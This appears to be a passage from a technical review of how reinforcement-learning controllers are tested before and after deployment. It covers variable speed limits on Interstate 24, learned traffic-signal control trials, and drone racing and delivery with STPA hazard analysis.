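
| Drivers who comply | Longest queue under the rules, relative to no control | Longest queue under the masked policy, relative to no control |
|---|---|---|
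| 5% | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 100% | 7.4 times | 4.1 times |

The abstract of *MARVEL* reports a 58.6 percent improvement in mobility over the rule-based controller, a figure that matches the scenario in which 50 percent of drivers comply. At 5 percent compliance, the level the team expected on this road, the same calculation gives 14 percent. Queues were also longer with either controller than with no signs. The team's model did not allow lower limits to increase the road's capacity, so the signs could only slow traffic down.

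Without masking, the policy broke the 10 mph rule about once per run in the first scenario and about twice per run in the third, but never in ten runs of the second. A team that tested only the second scenario could have wrongly concluded that the policy had learned the rule.

These simulations could show that a policy trained on eight signs still worked with 34, and under traffic and compliance conditions not used in training. They could reveal little about errors in the simulator, because training and testing used the same simulator and the same default model of how drivers follow each other. All the simulated jams came from merging traffic, and the tests covered only the westbound side, although the team later installed the policy in both directions.

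An open-loop trial on live data from the road followed from January 1 to March 8, 2024. The policy received the real sensor readings and computed limits, but the signs showed the old algorithm's limits. Zhang and colleagues published the results for one day, January 8. The policy lowered its limits ahead of stop-and-go waves, which the simulator had not produced in training, and reacted sensibly to a jam after a crash at about 9:10 that morning. This was useful evidence that the policy could cope with noisy sensors and real traffic patterns.

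But an open-loop trial cannot show how drivers respond. Suppose traffic on a crowded stretch slows to 48 mph. The policy chooses 70 because the jam is ending, and the speed-matching guard changes that to 50. In the trial, drivers never see the 50. Traffic speeds up by itself, the next readings are higher, and the log shows a short, reasonable warning. If the sign were live, drivers might obey it and stay at 48. The guard would then keep showing 50 for as long as the road stayed crowded, like the rule-based sign in the previous section that got stuck overnight. The policy and the guard work the same way in both cases, and only the drivers' reaction differs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this evaluation was not closed-loop, and call it a step towards further testing.

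The last stage was acceptance testing. Each new version of the software runs on live data at Vanderbilt for about a month while the team watches its behaviour. The team then connects it to the traffic center's software and goes through a checklist of responses. These tests can catch a lost connection, a wrongly formatted message or an obviously odd speed limit. They show whether the system works with the center's equipment, but provide little evidence about whether its speed limits make the road safer.

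Zhang and colleagues report no criterion for deciding when testing at any of these stages was adequate. They refined the algorithm until they judged its behaviour in the open-loop trial satisfactory. They do not specify how many days of live data were enough, or which kinds of traffic those days had to include. The policy was first tested with drivers who could see its speed limits when it launched on all 67 signs.

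The policy can choose only among five ordinary speed limits, the guards rule out the most confusing sequences, and drivers can see the road for themselves. A trial with real drivers was also the only way to learn how they would respond, so it would be unfair to call the team careless. The missing criterion matters more as a precedent, because agencies that want to repeat the project have no measure to adopt from it.

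### What the 98 percent figure counts

After six months and 34 million decisions, the team reported that the policy operated up to 98 percent of the time without intervention from the guards. The full results are less uniform:

| Share of the policy's outputs that no guard changed | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All signs, all day | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| All signs, peak hours | 78.4% | 84.4% |
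| Only signs with a 70 mph maximum, all day | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Only signs with a 70 mph maximum, peak hours | 93.0% | 86.5% |

The headline figure excludes six signs in each direction that have lower maximum speed limits. Excluding them is defensible because the team trained one policy for identical signs. The policy therefore chooses 70 mph on an empty road even where the maximum is 55, and the maximum-limit guard makes a trivial correction. But the six signs make up 17.6 percent of the westbound total, and the guard changed 16.1 percent of all westbound outputs, or about nine in ten of the outputs for those signs. In light traffic, the guard effectively sets the speed limit on them.

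The drop at peak hours matters more. Traffic flows freely for most of the day, when the right limit is 70 mph and a sign that always showed 70 would be correct. At eastbound peak hours, when the choice is hard, the guards changed more than one output in eight, even among the signs with a 70 mph maximum. Most of these changes came from speed matching, which changed 11.7 percent of outputs, compared with 5.2 percent at westbound peak hours. The simulated tests left out the eastbound direction. The higher rate there is what we would expect from a gap in testing, though it may be a coincidence, since the two directions differ in other ways.

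Throughout the table, Zhang and colleagues count the mask as part of the policy, so an output counts as unchanged even if the mask blocked the option the network preferred. An unchanged output broke none of the guards' rules, but it may still have been the wrong speed limit. The table therefore measures how often the other guards changed the system's output, and a separate test is needed to check whether its warnings were correct.

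### Better warnings than the old rules

The team ran such a test, and its results are the best evidence for the learned policy. The road has 276 cameras along about four miles that record the movement of individual vehicles. The researchers used these recordings to reconstruct the journeys of virtual cars on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. Whenever a car dropped below 30 mph between two signs, the sign it had just passed should have shown 30. This rule is a clear test oracle, and it does not depend on the reward or on the sensors that feed the policy.

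The learned system gave the correct warning in 88.6 percent of these cases, and the rule-based algorithm in 74.4 percent. The paper's abstract reports this difference of about 14 percentage points as a 14 percent improvement. The learned system missed about one in nine of the required warnings, and the rule-based algorithm about one in four. Their false warning rates were almost equal, at 1.6 and 1.7 percent.

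The system's measured success rate depended heavily on the data used to judge it. When the researchers used the same radar data that the system takes as input, the rate was 98.0 percent. The radar feed averages speeds over time and across lanes, so the system missed short slowdowns that this test also failed to count. When the policy received camera data instead, its success rate as measured by the cameras rose to 94.0 percent, which suggests that nearly half of the missed warnings were due to the sensors rather than the policy.

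The policy also responded faster to unexpected jams. Across the 546 that the researchers labelled between January and June 2024, it took less than a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rules and more than nine minutes for the first report to appear in the traffic center's database. Some of the center's staff now treat an unusual speed limit as a sign of a possible crash and point a camera at the area.

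These comparisons are between the old rules and the new policy with its guards, so they come closer to isolating the benefit of learning than anything in the crash data. They are imperfect because in June 2024 the old algorithm ran in open loop, on traffic that was responding to the new policy's speed limits, and because the accuracy test covered only seven signs, in one direction, in the mornings.

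### Crashes

The abstract of the 2025 paper also states that the variable speed limit system reduced the crash rate by 26 percent and the rate of secondary crashes, which result from earlier ones, by 50 percent. The researchers compared the year before June 20, 2023 with the year after. They divided crashes according to whether the nearest sign was active, meaning that it showed a limit below its maximum. For the first year, when there were no variable limits, they ran the old sensor data through the algorithm to see whether the sign would have been active.

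| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Sign inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The 26 percent appears to come from adding the 14 percent fall to the 12 percent rise. This assumes that crashes near active signs would also have risen by 12 percent without the system. The Vanderbilt group later used the 14 percent figure in Gigax's statement on the system's first anniversary, *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*.

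The state's final report also gives a 14 percent fall, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026). The monthly crash figures are the same, falling from 18.4 to 15.8, and one of the Vanderbilt researchers is among the state report's authors, so this is not independent confirmation.

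Even the 14 percent fall is uncertain. The monthly rates correspond to about 221 and 190 crashes a year. If crashes occur independently, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 29 percent to a rise of 4 percent. The total did not fall, but traffic grew by 6.6 percent, so the rate per vehicle improved slightly.

Classifying crashes by whether nearby signs were active may also have created part of the effect. Crashes near active signs fell by 2.6 a month, and crashes near inactive signs rose by 2.9. This could have happened either because the signs prevented crashes while growing traffic caused others, or because the method classified a few crashes a month differently in the second year. The state had replaced its radar sensors in the meantime. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, found the old radar data too limited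 to represent conditions before the signs, and used another supplier's data for their speed comparisons. One lesson from the project, published in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026), is to make sure that data are reliable before collecting a baseline.

The crash figures in this comparison are mainly evidence about variable speed limits in general, and they don't isolate the effect of the learned policy. The "after" year began in June 2023 and the policy took over in March 2024, so it controlled the signs for only about 104 of the 366 days. Written rules set the limits for most of the year.

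Gu and Han's evaluation, which the state commissioned from the University of Tennessee, has a better design for that broader question. They used three other stretches of interstate near Nashville to predict how many crashes I-24 would have had without the signs. I-24 had 1,130 rear-end crashes, 14 percent fewer than the 1,314 predicted (the match with the Vanderbilt figure is a coincidence). Sideswipe crashes were 3 percent below the prediction. Warnings about queues should reduce rear-end crashes. The result for serious injuries is less reliable, because they report a reduction of 18 percent but their table lists 34 such crashes, more than the 29 predicted.

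The two groups also disagree about secondary crashes. For almost the same pair of years, the Vanderbilt figures fall from about 86 to 43, while Gu and Han count 97 and 78. Gu and Han's count rose again to 96 in the following year, from July 2024 to June 2025, which was the first full year under the learned policy according to the Vanderbilt timeline. The rise is weak evidence that the policy performs worse than the rules, because traffic was still growing and Gu and Han warn that nobody has reconciled the crash databases, but it is a reason not to credit the policy with halving secondary crashes.

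Slowing traffic can also add delay, and here too the evaluations differ. Gu and Han found that the median peak-hour delay per mile rose by 41 percent westbound, with congestion starting earlier and lasting longer. They attribute part of this to growing traffic. The state's report found a negligible change in average travel times with 8 percent more traffic. Simulations had shown longer queues under either algorithm, which fits Gu and Han's result better.

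A cleaner comparison would alternate the rules and the learned policy on the same road, for example week by week, so that growing traffic and new sensors affect both equally. At 16 to 18 crashes a month near active signs, a trial that counted crashes would need between six and seven years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 14 percent difference. Missed warnings and hard braking are far more frequent, so a trial that counted those instead could produce an answer within months, provided that they predict crashes.

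### Is the policy still in control?

The anniversary statement, from about March 2025, reports 70 million decisions on 55 million trips. If 67 signs each made one decision every 30 seconds, they would make about that many in a year, so the system had run almost without interruption. The two federal summaries appeared in July and August 2026, but their data end in December 2024, so they do not show whether the policy still sets the limits in late 2026.

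Sources disagree about when the learned controller was launched. Gu and Han, who did not evaluate the AI system, date its deployment to late summer 2025. The Vanderbilt papers and the federal timeline both give March 2024, and the Vanderbilt group has published the system's output from April 2024. The earlier date is much better supported, and Gu and Han may be referring to a later version.

By December 2024, the team had put 16 software releases through its test procedure, and some of them refined the speed limit algorithm. The 70 million decisions therefore came from a changing system. They are also far from 70 million independent tests, because the system makes the same easy choice for a sign on an empty road at night hundreds of times in a row. Any claim about the system's failure rate would have to allow for this repetition.

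## Traffic lights controlled by reinforcement learning

Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, whereas drivers on Interstate 24 can ignore a speed limit. A policy that controls traffic lights therefore affects traffic more directly than one that sets speed limits, and testers can predict its effects with less guesswork about compliance. Researchers have trained signal policies in simulators since the 1990s, but few of these policies have controlled real junctions, and most published results from those trials come from the organisations that ran them.

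### From queues to green lights

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical policy. It controls a four-way junction where traffic from each direction can go straight or turn left, which makes eight movements. Engineers call the signal for one movement a phase. Two phases can run together if their traffic does not conflict, and the standard layout allows eight such pairs. The policy's neural network takes 18 inputs, which are the number of vehicles in each of the ten approach lanes and how long each of the eight phases has been green, and picks the next pair.

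The reward depends on the delay $d_v$, in seconds, of every vehicle approaching the junction:

$$r_t = -\sum_{v} \frac{d_v}{300}$$

A driver delayed by a minute lowers the reward by 0.2 points at each decision, as much as twelve drivers delayed by five seconds each. A lone driver's long wait on a side road counts, but the shorter delays of many drivers on the main road can outweigh it.

Other policies adjust only the timing. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) present one in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*. It keeps the phases in a fixed order, because drivers expect one, and lengthens or shortens the next green by a few seconds.

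The choice of reward matters most in heavy traffic. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards on a simulated junction in Greater Manchester. At 1,714 vehicles an hour, the average wait was 6.1 seconds with a reward for average speed, adjusted for demand, and 7.2 seconds with a reward for reducing stopped time. At 2,400 vehicles an hour, slightly more than the junction can serve, the waits were 14.3 and 29.2 seconds. Tests at the lower volume alone would have made the two policies look almost equally good. Each figure comes from the best of ten training runs, so a team that trains only once may do worse.

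### What the roadside cabinet enforces

A signal controller, a conventional computer in a cabinet beside the junction, switches the lamps. In the Manchester simulation, the policy requests a set of green lights, and an emulated controller carries out the request within its own limits. The controller holds each green for a minimum time, leaves a clearance interval between conflicting greens so that the junction can empty, and makes only the transitions that the real junction allows. Cabinets in the United States also contain a separate monitor that switches the junction to flashing lights if conflicting greens come on together.

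If a junction has a logic unit that blocks conflicting green lights, even a network with random weights could not give crossing streams a green light at the same time, though it would cause very long queues. For this reason, Cabrejas Egea and colleagues left accident avoidance out of their rewards. Müller, Rangras and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, built a similar logic unit into their training simulator, so their tests cover the policy and the logic unit together.

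These limits don't cap how long anyone waits. In the Manchester simulation, the policy can keep extending a green indefinitely, 0.6 seconds at a time. Designers can add a maximum green time, as Huang and colleagues do. The Manchester simulation had no pedestrians and no pedestrian stage. If pedestrians appear in neither a policy's observations nor its reward, training doesn't teach it to let them cross, and people who wait too long may cross on red.

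Traffic queues can cause harm well away from the junction. Wang, Severino and colleagues (2022) report in *Deploying a Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control Algorithm* that city engineers in Chattanooga, Tennessee, wanted to keep queues on Shallowford Road from backing up onto a highway. Drivers leaving the highway at high speed could run into such a queue even if every signal was obeying the signal cabinet's rules.

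Earlier policies also handle emergency vehicles and traffic incidents poorly, according to *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Some junctions have equipment that overrides normal control to give an ambulance a green light. The override works whatever the policy has chosen, but it helps less if the policy has already let a long queue build up in front of the ambulance.

### Policies in unfamiliar traffic

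Kwesiga and colleagues tested how well a policy performs when traffic differs from the traffic it was trained on. They simulated one invented junction and trained two policies, one on a single demand pattern (A) and the other on three (A, B and C). A demand pattern specifies how many vehicles per hour make each movement through the junction. They then tested both policies on A and on three new patterns, D, E and F.

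The baseline was actuated control, the usual practice in the United States, in which detectors extend or end a green according to fixed rules. The researchers optimised its timings separately for each test pattern but did not retrain the policies, so the learned controllers faced a stronger opponent than in many earlier studies. They also measured how much the patterns differ, on a scale where 0 means identical:

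| Test pattern | Difference from A | Difference from the closest of A, B and C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Both policies beat actuated control on all eight movements, with 11 to 32% less delay |
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Both beat it on most movements, but not on westbound through traffic |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | The three-pattern policy did better than the other on the busier movements |
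| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | The one-pattern policy did worse than actuated control on eastbound traffic; the three-pattern policy beat it on most movements |

Training on varied demand clearly helped. However, the abstract's claim that the three-pattern policy consistently outperformed actuated control even under highly dissimilar demand is too strong. On pattern D, the policy caused slightly longer delays than actuated control for two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour each. Pattern D is also much closer to the policy's training demand than the figure of 0.603 suggests, because it is fairly similar to pattern B, which was used in training. No test pattern was more than 0.349 from the nearest training pattern.

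The left turns also show why it is useful to report results for each movement. An average over the whole junction would have hidden the left-turn results behind the gains on busier movements.

Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness on a simulated road with five closely spaced junctions in Taoyuan, Taiwan. They trained policies on peak traffic of about 4,800 vehicles an hour and also tested them on late-evening traffic of about 1,800. Some policies trained with the same share of drivers turning in every episode, and others with shares that varied at random. One baseline was MaxPressure, a rule that chooses phases according to imbalances in queue lengths. These are the average travel times, with the learned policies in the versions that also observe neighbouring junctions:

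| Controller | Peak | Late evening |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 384 s | 129 s |
| MaxPressure | 266 s | 127 s |
| Policy trained with constant turning shares | 250 s | 130 s |
| Policy trained with varied turning shares | 231 s | 124 s |

A tester who ran only the peak hour would have ranked the third controller above both conventional ones, but in the evening it was slightly slower than either. Huang and colleagues attribute this to constant turning shares, which let a policy memorise a timetable, such as switching every 15 seconds, without learning to respond to the vehicles it observes.

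Song, Eder and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors*. They trained policies for three junctions in a row at a single level of demand, 700 vehicles an hour from each direction, and then tested them on many combinations of demand. For each controller they mapped the capacity region, the set of demands at which queues stay stable instead of growing without end. All three types of policy had a substantially larger region than MaxPressure. This doesn't contradict the Taoyuan results, because a policy can keep queues stable and still be slower than a simple rule in light traffic. The simulated drivers in this study also never turned, so the turning shares that mattered in Taoyuan could not vary.

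### Simulated gains depend on the baseline

Several studies that simulated real streets report large improvements. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) summarises a study in which a policy that takes account of upstream congestion controlled 12 junctions on Sheppard Avenue. The policy cut the total time vehicles spent in the network by up to 19 percent, from 2,303 hours under the city's signal plan to 1,878. *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control* (Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation of a road in Coral Gables, Florida, with 4.9 to 19.9 percent less delay than under actuated control, depending on the time of day.

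These percentages are hard to compare because the baselines differ. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports that the same policy reduced delay by 46.3 percent relative to fixed timings but by 34.4 percent relative to actuated control. The study varied demand by only 15 percent in either direction, a much easier test than pattern D. It also covers a single junction, where a policy can appear to reduce delay by passing congestion on to the next one.

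### Trials on real streets

The earliest trial took place in Greater Manchester. The British company VivaCity installed its first learned controller at a junction on the Salford border in January 2020 and added two neighbouring junctions in mid-2020, according to ITS International's *Vivacity demos AI junction control*. By 2021, one policy could control five junctions together. The company's own account, Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, describes a test at one junction that compared the policy with another form of control. The policy ran from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. without constant human monitoring, and staff received automatic alerts about faults or poor performance. VivaCity reported 30 percent shorter journey times on key routes, but this was an early result and it expected to measure the effect more thoroughly.

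The same article gives a reason for caution about that figure. It states that the performance of SCOOT, a widely used British control system, often degrades by up to 30 percent over time because recalibration is expensive. A new controller could therefore show a large gain mainly because the old one had not been recalibrated.

A later VivaCity pilot in Cambridge fits this concern. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a public body's programme, reports that the system managed vehicle congestion about as well as the existing MOVA controller. VivaCity's chief executive describes that controller as recalibrated and top-performing. The benefits were for pedestrians and cyclists, whom the new sensors detect better. The programme also mentions a 23 percent reduction in journey times at one Salford junction in 2021, after trials at 15 junctions over four years.

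The German research institute Fraunhofer tested a learned policy at one junction in the town of Lemgo. The policy sent its choices to the junction's control device, and a safety layer enforced the traffic rules. Its reward included travel time for pedestrians as well as vehicles. Müller (2024), in *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*, reports that travel time fell by about 10 percent on average across nine comparisons with conventional control, each lasting from one to several hours. The team chose periods with similar traffic and checked the result against Google's data on vehicle movements up to 300 metres away, since the cameras could not see the ends of long queues. These precautions are sensible, but nine short comparisons in medium and heavy traffic cover few of the conditions that occur at a junction in a year. Fraunhofer describes the trial as the first in the world, although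 the Manchester controller seems to have come earlier.

Zou and colleagues report the largest deployment by number of drivers. They trained a small language model to control traffic signals, first on decisions approved by traffic experts and then by reinforcement learning in a simulator. They state that it manages signals for more than 55,000 drivers a day and has reduced average queues by more than 5 percent and operators' workload by more than half. These figures come from the developers, some of whom work for the technology company PCITECH.

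Some "AI traffic lights" do not use reinforcement learning. At a junction in San Anselmo, California, a controller simulates traffic up to ten times a second and picks the best of the allowed signal plans. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) reports that it cut time spent at the junction by about 30 percent. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) describes a system at 19 Beijing junctions that uses a large AI model to generate timing plans. The results from these two systems are not evidence about learned policies of the kind tested in Taoyuan or Lemgo.

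### Why few policies leave the simulator

In a simulator, a policy can receive an exact, timely count of the vehicles in every lane at every step. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, write that on a real street, sensor data may be missing or poor, the control program may not run reliably, and its messages may not reach the signals. Their Chattanooga trial used model predictive control, which calculates signal timings from an explicit model of traffic, but a learned policy would face the same problems.

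The trial covered four junctions for two hours a day over four days in June 2021. Those eight hours of control required a lot of work. Where the cameras gave no good data, the team substituted constant values based on past traffic. Software checked that each new timing was valid before sending it, engineers watched the junctions on camera, and the junctions returned to their old timings after each session.

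A missing reading can be especially harmful to a learned policy. If a failed camera reports zero vehicles, the network receives the same input as for an empty lane and may never give that lane a green light. The cabinet would not prevent this, since a long red breaks none of its rules on conflicts or clearance. When a detector fails, conventional controllers usually operate as if a vehicle were always waiting, and a learned system needs an equivalent.

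Equipment is another obstacle. The Lemgo team had planned to control ten junctions but managed only one because of the effort needed to upgrade them, according to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022). At that junction, the wireless link between the sensors and the cabinet had outages until the team used a more stable frequency. A follow-up, Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK*, aims to control several connected junctions.

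In *Alleviating Traffic Congestion*, Fang and Sadeh write that authorities need assurance that a signal policy complies with standards, and that most simulations treat all vehicles as identical cars. They also write that, to their knowledge, nobody had deployed a learned signal policy. This claim overlooks the Manchester trials.

### What a test suite should vary

These problems suggest a list of conditions for testing a signal policy. The published studies cover the first two much better than the rest:

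| Condition to vary | What the studies did |
|---|---|
| Total traffic | Cabrejas Egea and colleagues used three levels, Huang and colleagues two, and Song and colleagues many combinations |
| Origins and turning shares | Kwesiga and colleagues tested four patterns; Huang and colleagues varied turning shares in training |
| Road layout | Song and colleagues moved a policy from three junctions to 13 |
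| Incidents and emergency vehicles | Zou and colleagues tested simulated incidents |
| Pedestrians | The Lemgo reward included them; the Manchester simulation left them out |
| Sensor faults | Kwesiga and colleagues leave these to future work |
| Lost or late messages | Wang and colleagues and the Lemgo team dealt with these in the field |
| Driver behaviour | Kwesiga and colleagues kept the simulator's default settings |

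Testers cannot try every combination of conditions, and the conditions interact. For example, a failed camera on a side road is harmless at night, when the road is empty, but may trap dozens of drivers at rush hour.

Average delay is a poor way to judge whether a policy passes such tests, because a policy can improve it while a few people wait far too long. A road authority could instead set a maximum wait for any driver or pedestrian, and a point on each approach that the queue must not reach. It could apply these limits without knowing the ideal signal timing. The maximum wait would also reveal the failed camera, because a driver in the unseen lane would exceed it even if the junction's average delay improved.

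## Drone navigation and landing

Some learned drones have no safeguard between the neural network and the motors comparable to the roadside cabinet at a junction, which blocks conflicting green lights whatever the policy chooses. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone whose neural network sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, so a person watching has little chance of correcting a mistake in time.

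Most published contests between drones flown by learned policies and drones flown by people come from racing, where a crash damages little besides the drone. There is much less evidence from flights near people.

### Races against human champions

In 2022, a system called Swift became the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe its races against three pilots on a 75-metre indoor track with seven gates. Each race was three laps, and Swift used only its own camera and motion sensors. Another policy, described in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), outraced the same pilots in time trials in June 2022, but it had near-perfect position data from a motion-capture system, which tracks the drone from outside.

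Swift's policy was trained in a simulator and rewarded for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view of the camera. The team then flew the real drone around the track, measured how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulator's, added those differences to the simulator, and trained the policy further. Swift won 15 of 25 races. Of its ten losses, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower.

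The policy received no information about the other drone, which helps to explain the collisions. Swift also raced on the track that supplied its training data, so the results are little evidence of how it would fly in unfamiliar places. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if the track looks different than it did in training, for example under other lighting. Swift was also not trained to recover from a crash, whereas the human pilots could often carry on after one.

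The April 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi was a harder test, because the organisers designed the track and banned outside positioning systems. The drone in *MonoRace*, from Delft University of Technology, beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. The published results list no finishing time for the human in any of those three heats or for either drone in the final, which suggests that crashes decided these races as much as speed did.

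The Delft team also compared the simulator with real flights. It ran each of its networks 100 times in simulation while varying the drone's physical properties by up to 30 percent, and each succeeded in about 90 percent of runs. Real completion times closely matched the simulated ones. Crash rates were less predictable, because the simulator did not accurately reproduce errors in the position estimates that the drone derives from its camera. The most reliable network completed 38 of 43 real flights. This 88.4 percent success rate is close to the simulated one, but 43 flights are compatible with a true rate of about 75 to 96 percent. Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the mishaps to development work or hardware.

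*Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that a human pilot, Minchan Kim, won the next season's final in January 2026. He beat a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute by five heats to four, after the drone clipped a gate in the last heat and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, told Dajani that unfamiliar lighting can affect the camera and that a nearby drone can disturb the sensors. The team trains with disturbances, but she said that some problems are discovered only after a real flight. Neither Dajani nor the organiser, A2RL, states whether this drone was trained with reinforcement learning, so the result is evidence about autonomous racing in general.

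The AI Grand Prix, a newer American contest founded by the defence company Anduril, makes it harder to memorise a course. Brejlová describes its semi-final in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších*. Every team flew the same model of drone, and none knew the exact positions of the gates beforehand. One drone flew into the first gate at full speed and broke apart. A Czech team that flew slowly, looking for one gate at a time, came ninth of 15 and qualified for the final in Ohio.

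### Sharing the air with other drones

A drone near people will also meet other aircraft, and skill at flying alone does not carry over to flying among them. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) put four copies of a policy trained alone into one simulated race. All four followed the same racing line, and the probability of a collision at the first gate was 85 percent.

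Four policies trained together avoided one another almost perfectly, but only because each had adapted to its particular partners. When the researchers raced each policy against copies of itself, average completion fell to about 60 percent of the race, a failure that tests with only the original partners would have missed.

League play worked best. In this method, a policy trains against a changing pool of opponents that includes its own earlier versions and policies trained in other ways. The resulting policy completed about 90 percent of the race with four drones on the course and 56 percent with eight, a larger number of drones than it had trained with. In real one-on-one races against Marvin Schaepper, one of the champions who had faced Swift, the policy finished all five, while Schaepper covered 53 percent of the distance on average. But the two drones touched in mid-air in one of those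 races, so a completion rate of 100 percent doesn't rule out the kind of event that matters most near people. The drones weighed 220 grams and flew in an arena with motion capture.

### Delivery, inspection and military flight

Delivery companies already fly drones near people on a large scale. Zipline has flown more than 130 million autonomous miles and made 2.5 million commercial deliveries, according to Scientific American. Amazon plans to reach nearly 500 US cities and towns by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* (2026). Neither account says that reinforcement learning flies the aircraft, and autonomous flight does not require it, so these miles should not count as evidence for learned policies. Zipline also makes over 9,000 test flights a week, according to DroneDJ, whereas research papers on drones with learned policies often report a few dozen real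 flights or fewer.

Drone inspection is closer to the research on learned policies. In *Semantically-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inspection Path Planning*, Malczyk, Kulkarni and Alexis (2025) flew a learned inspection policy on a real aerial robot, in surroundings and among objects that were not part of its training. *Autonomous UAV Flight Navigation in Confined Spaces* (2025) tested policies for ventilation ducts only in a simulator. A policy trained with one standard algorithm completed the course without a collision, while a policy trained with another completed only the first segments.

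In *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), a single policy flew a drone through three laboratory obstacle courses and succeeded less often as the obstacles became denser. A flight counted as a success only if the drone touched nothing. The policy succeeded in five of five flights on the sparsest course, five of six on the next, and four of six on the densest. Both crashes on the densest course happened in cluttered pockets, where the policy also tended to fail in simulation, so the simulations predicted the type of failure.

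Other flights suggest that learned policies are less fragile than critics assume. *RAPTOR* (2025) describes a network with only 2,084 adjustable parameters that flew ten different real drones, weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, in tests that included outdoor flight and wind. *Crazyflow* (2026) describes a policy trained without varying the simulated drone. The drone remained stable when flown with a low battery, with a propeller guard missing, and with an extra 11 grams, about a quarter of its weight. These tests check whether a drone can hold its course, which is easier than finding a safe course.

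On May 28 and June 3, 2025, an agent trained by reinforcement learning flew a crewed Saab Gripen E fighter, the largest aircraft in this record, over the Baltic Sea. The defence company Helsing (2025) trained the agent, Centaur, for air combat beyond visual range. Centaur had full control of the aircraft, but a safety pilot could take over at any time. The U.S. Air Force's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* describes machine-learning agents flying an uncrewed jet after training that combined simulation with tests on real hardware. Both accounts come from organisations that ran the flights, and neither gives a failure rate. The flights show that military authorities will let a learned policy fly under close supervision in airspace they control.

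### Hazard analysis in five steps

A race result is a poor basis for deciding whether a drone may carry parcels, because racing rewards a risk of crashing that a delivery service could not accept. Hazard analysis starts instead from the harm to avoid. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control. Older methods treat it as a chain of broken components, but a drone can fly into a tree with every component working. STPA has five steps:

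1. Analysts list the losses to prevent, such as injury, and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of which parts command which others and what feedback comes back.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if it never comes, if it comes in the wrong situation, if it comes too early or too late, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long.
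4. They work out loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might occur.
5. They write safety requirements that would prevent it.

In a conventional drone, a path planner might send a "climb" command to clear a tree. At the third step, analysts would note that a late climb leads to a collision. At the fourth, they might trace the delay to a slow distance sensor, and at the fifth they would set a maximum delay for that sensor.

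A learned policy has no "climb" command, and it avoids a tree through a pattern of hundreds of control outputs. Asking the four questions about every output in every state would be impractical, so Senczyszyn and colleagues divide the mission into phases instead of dividing the controller. In their version, RL-STPA, the policy trains on the complete mission, and testers then examine and score it separately on each phase. Experiments replace most of the reasoning about the control diagram. The testers disturb the simulated flight (perturbation testing) to find which disturbances lead to a hazard. They use the results in further training and repeat the cycle until the policy meets the requirements.

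### A simulated delivery in a forest

Senczyszyn and colleagues, whose work the US Army funded, applied the method to a simulated drone that takes off, crosses open air, flies through a forest and delivers a package. The drone may fly at up to 15 metres per second, must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and must deliver the package within 0.5 metres of the target. At top speed, it covers 0.25 metres in 17 milliseconds.

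The analysis lists four losses: death or injury, property damage, damage to the drone, and mission failure. It also lists three hazards: coming too close to an obstacle or another aircraft, failing to reach the destination, and failing to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. The two system-level constraints cover only the first hazard. The drone must keep its distance, and if it doesn't, something must detect the violation and act to prevent a collision.

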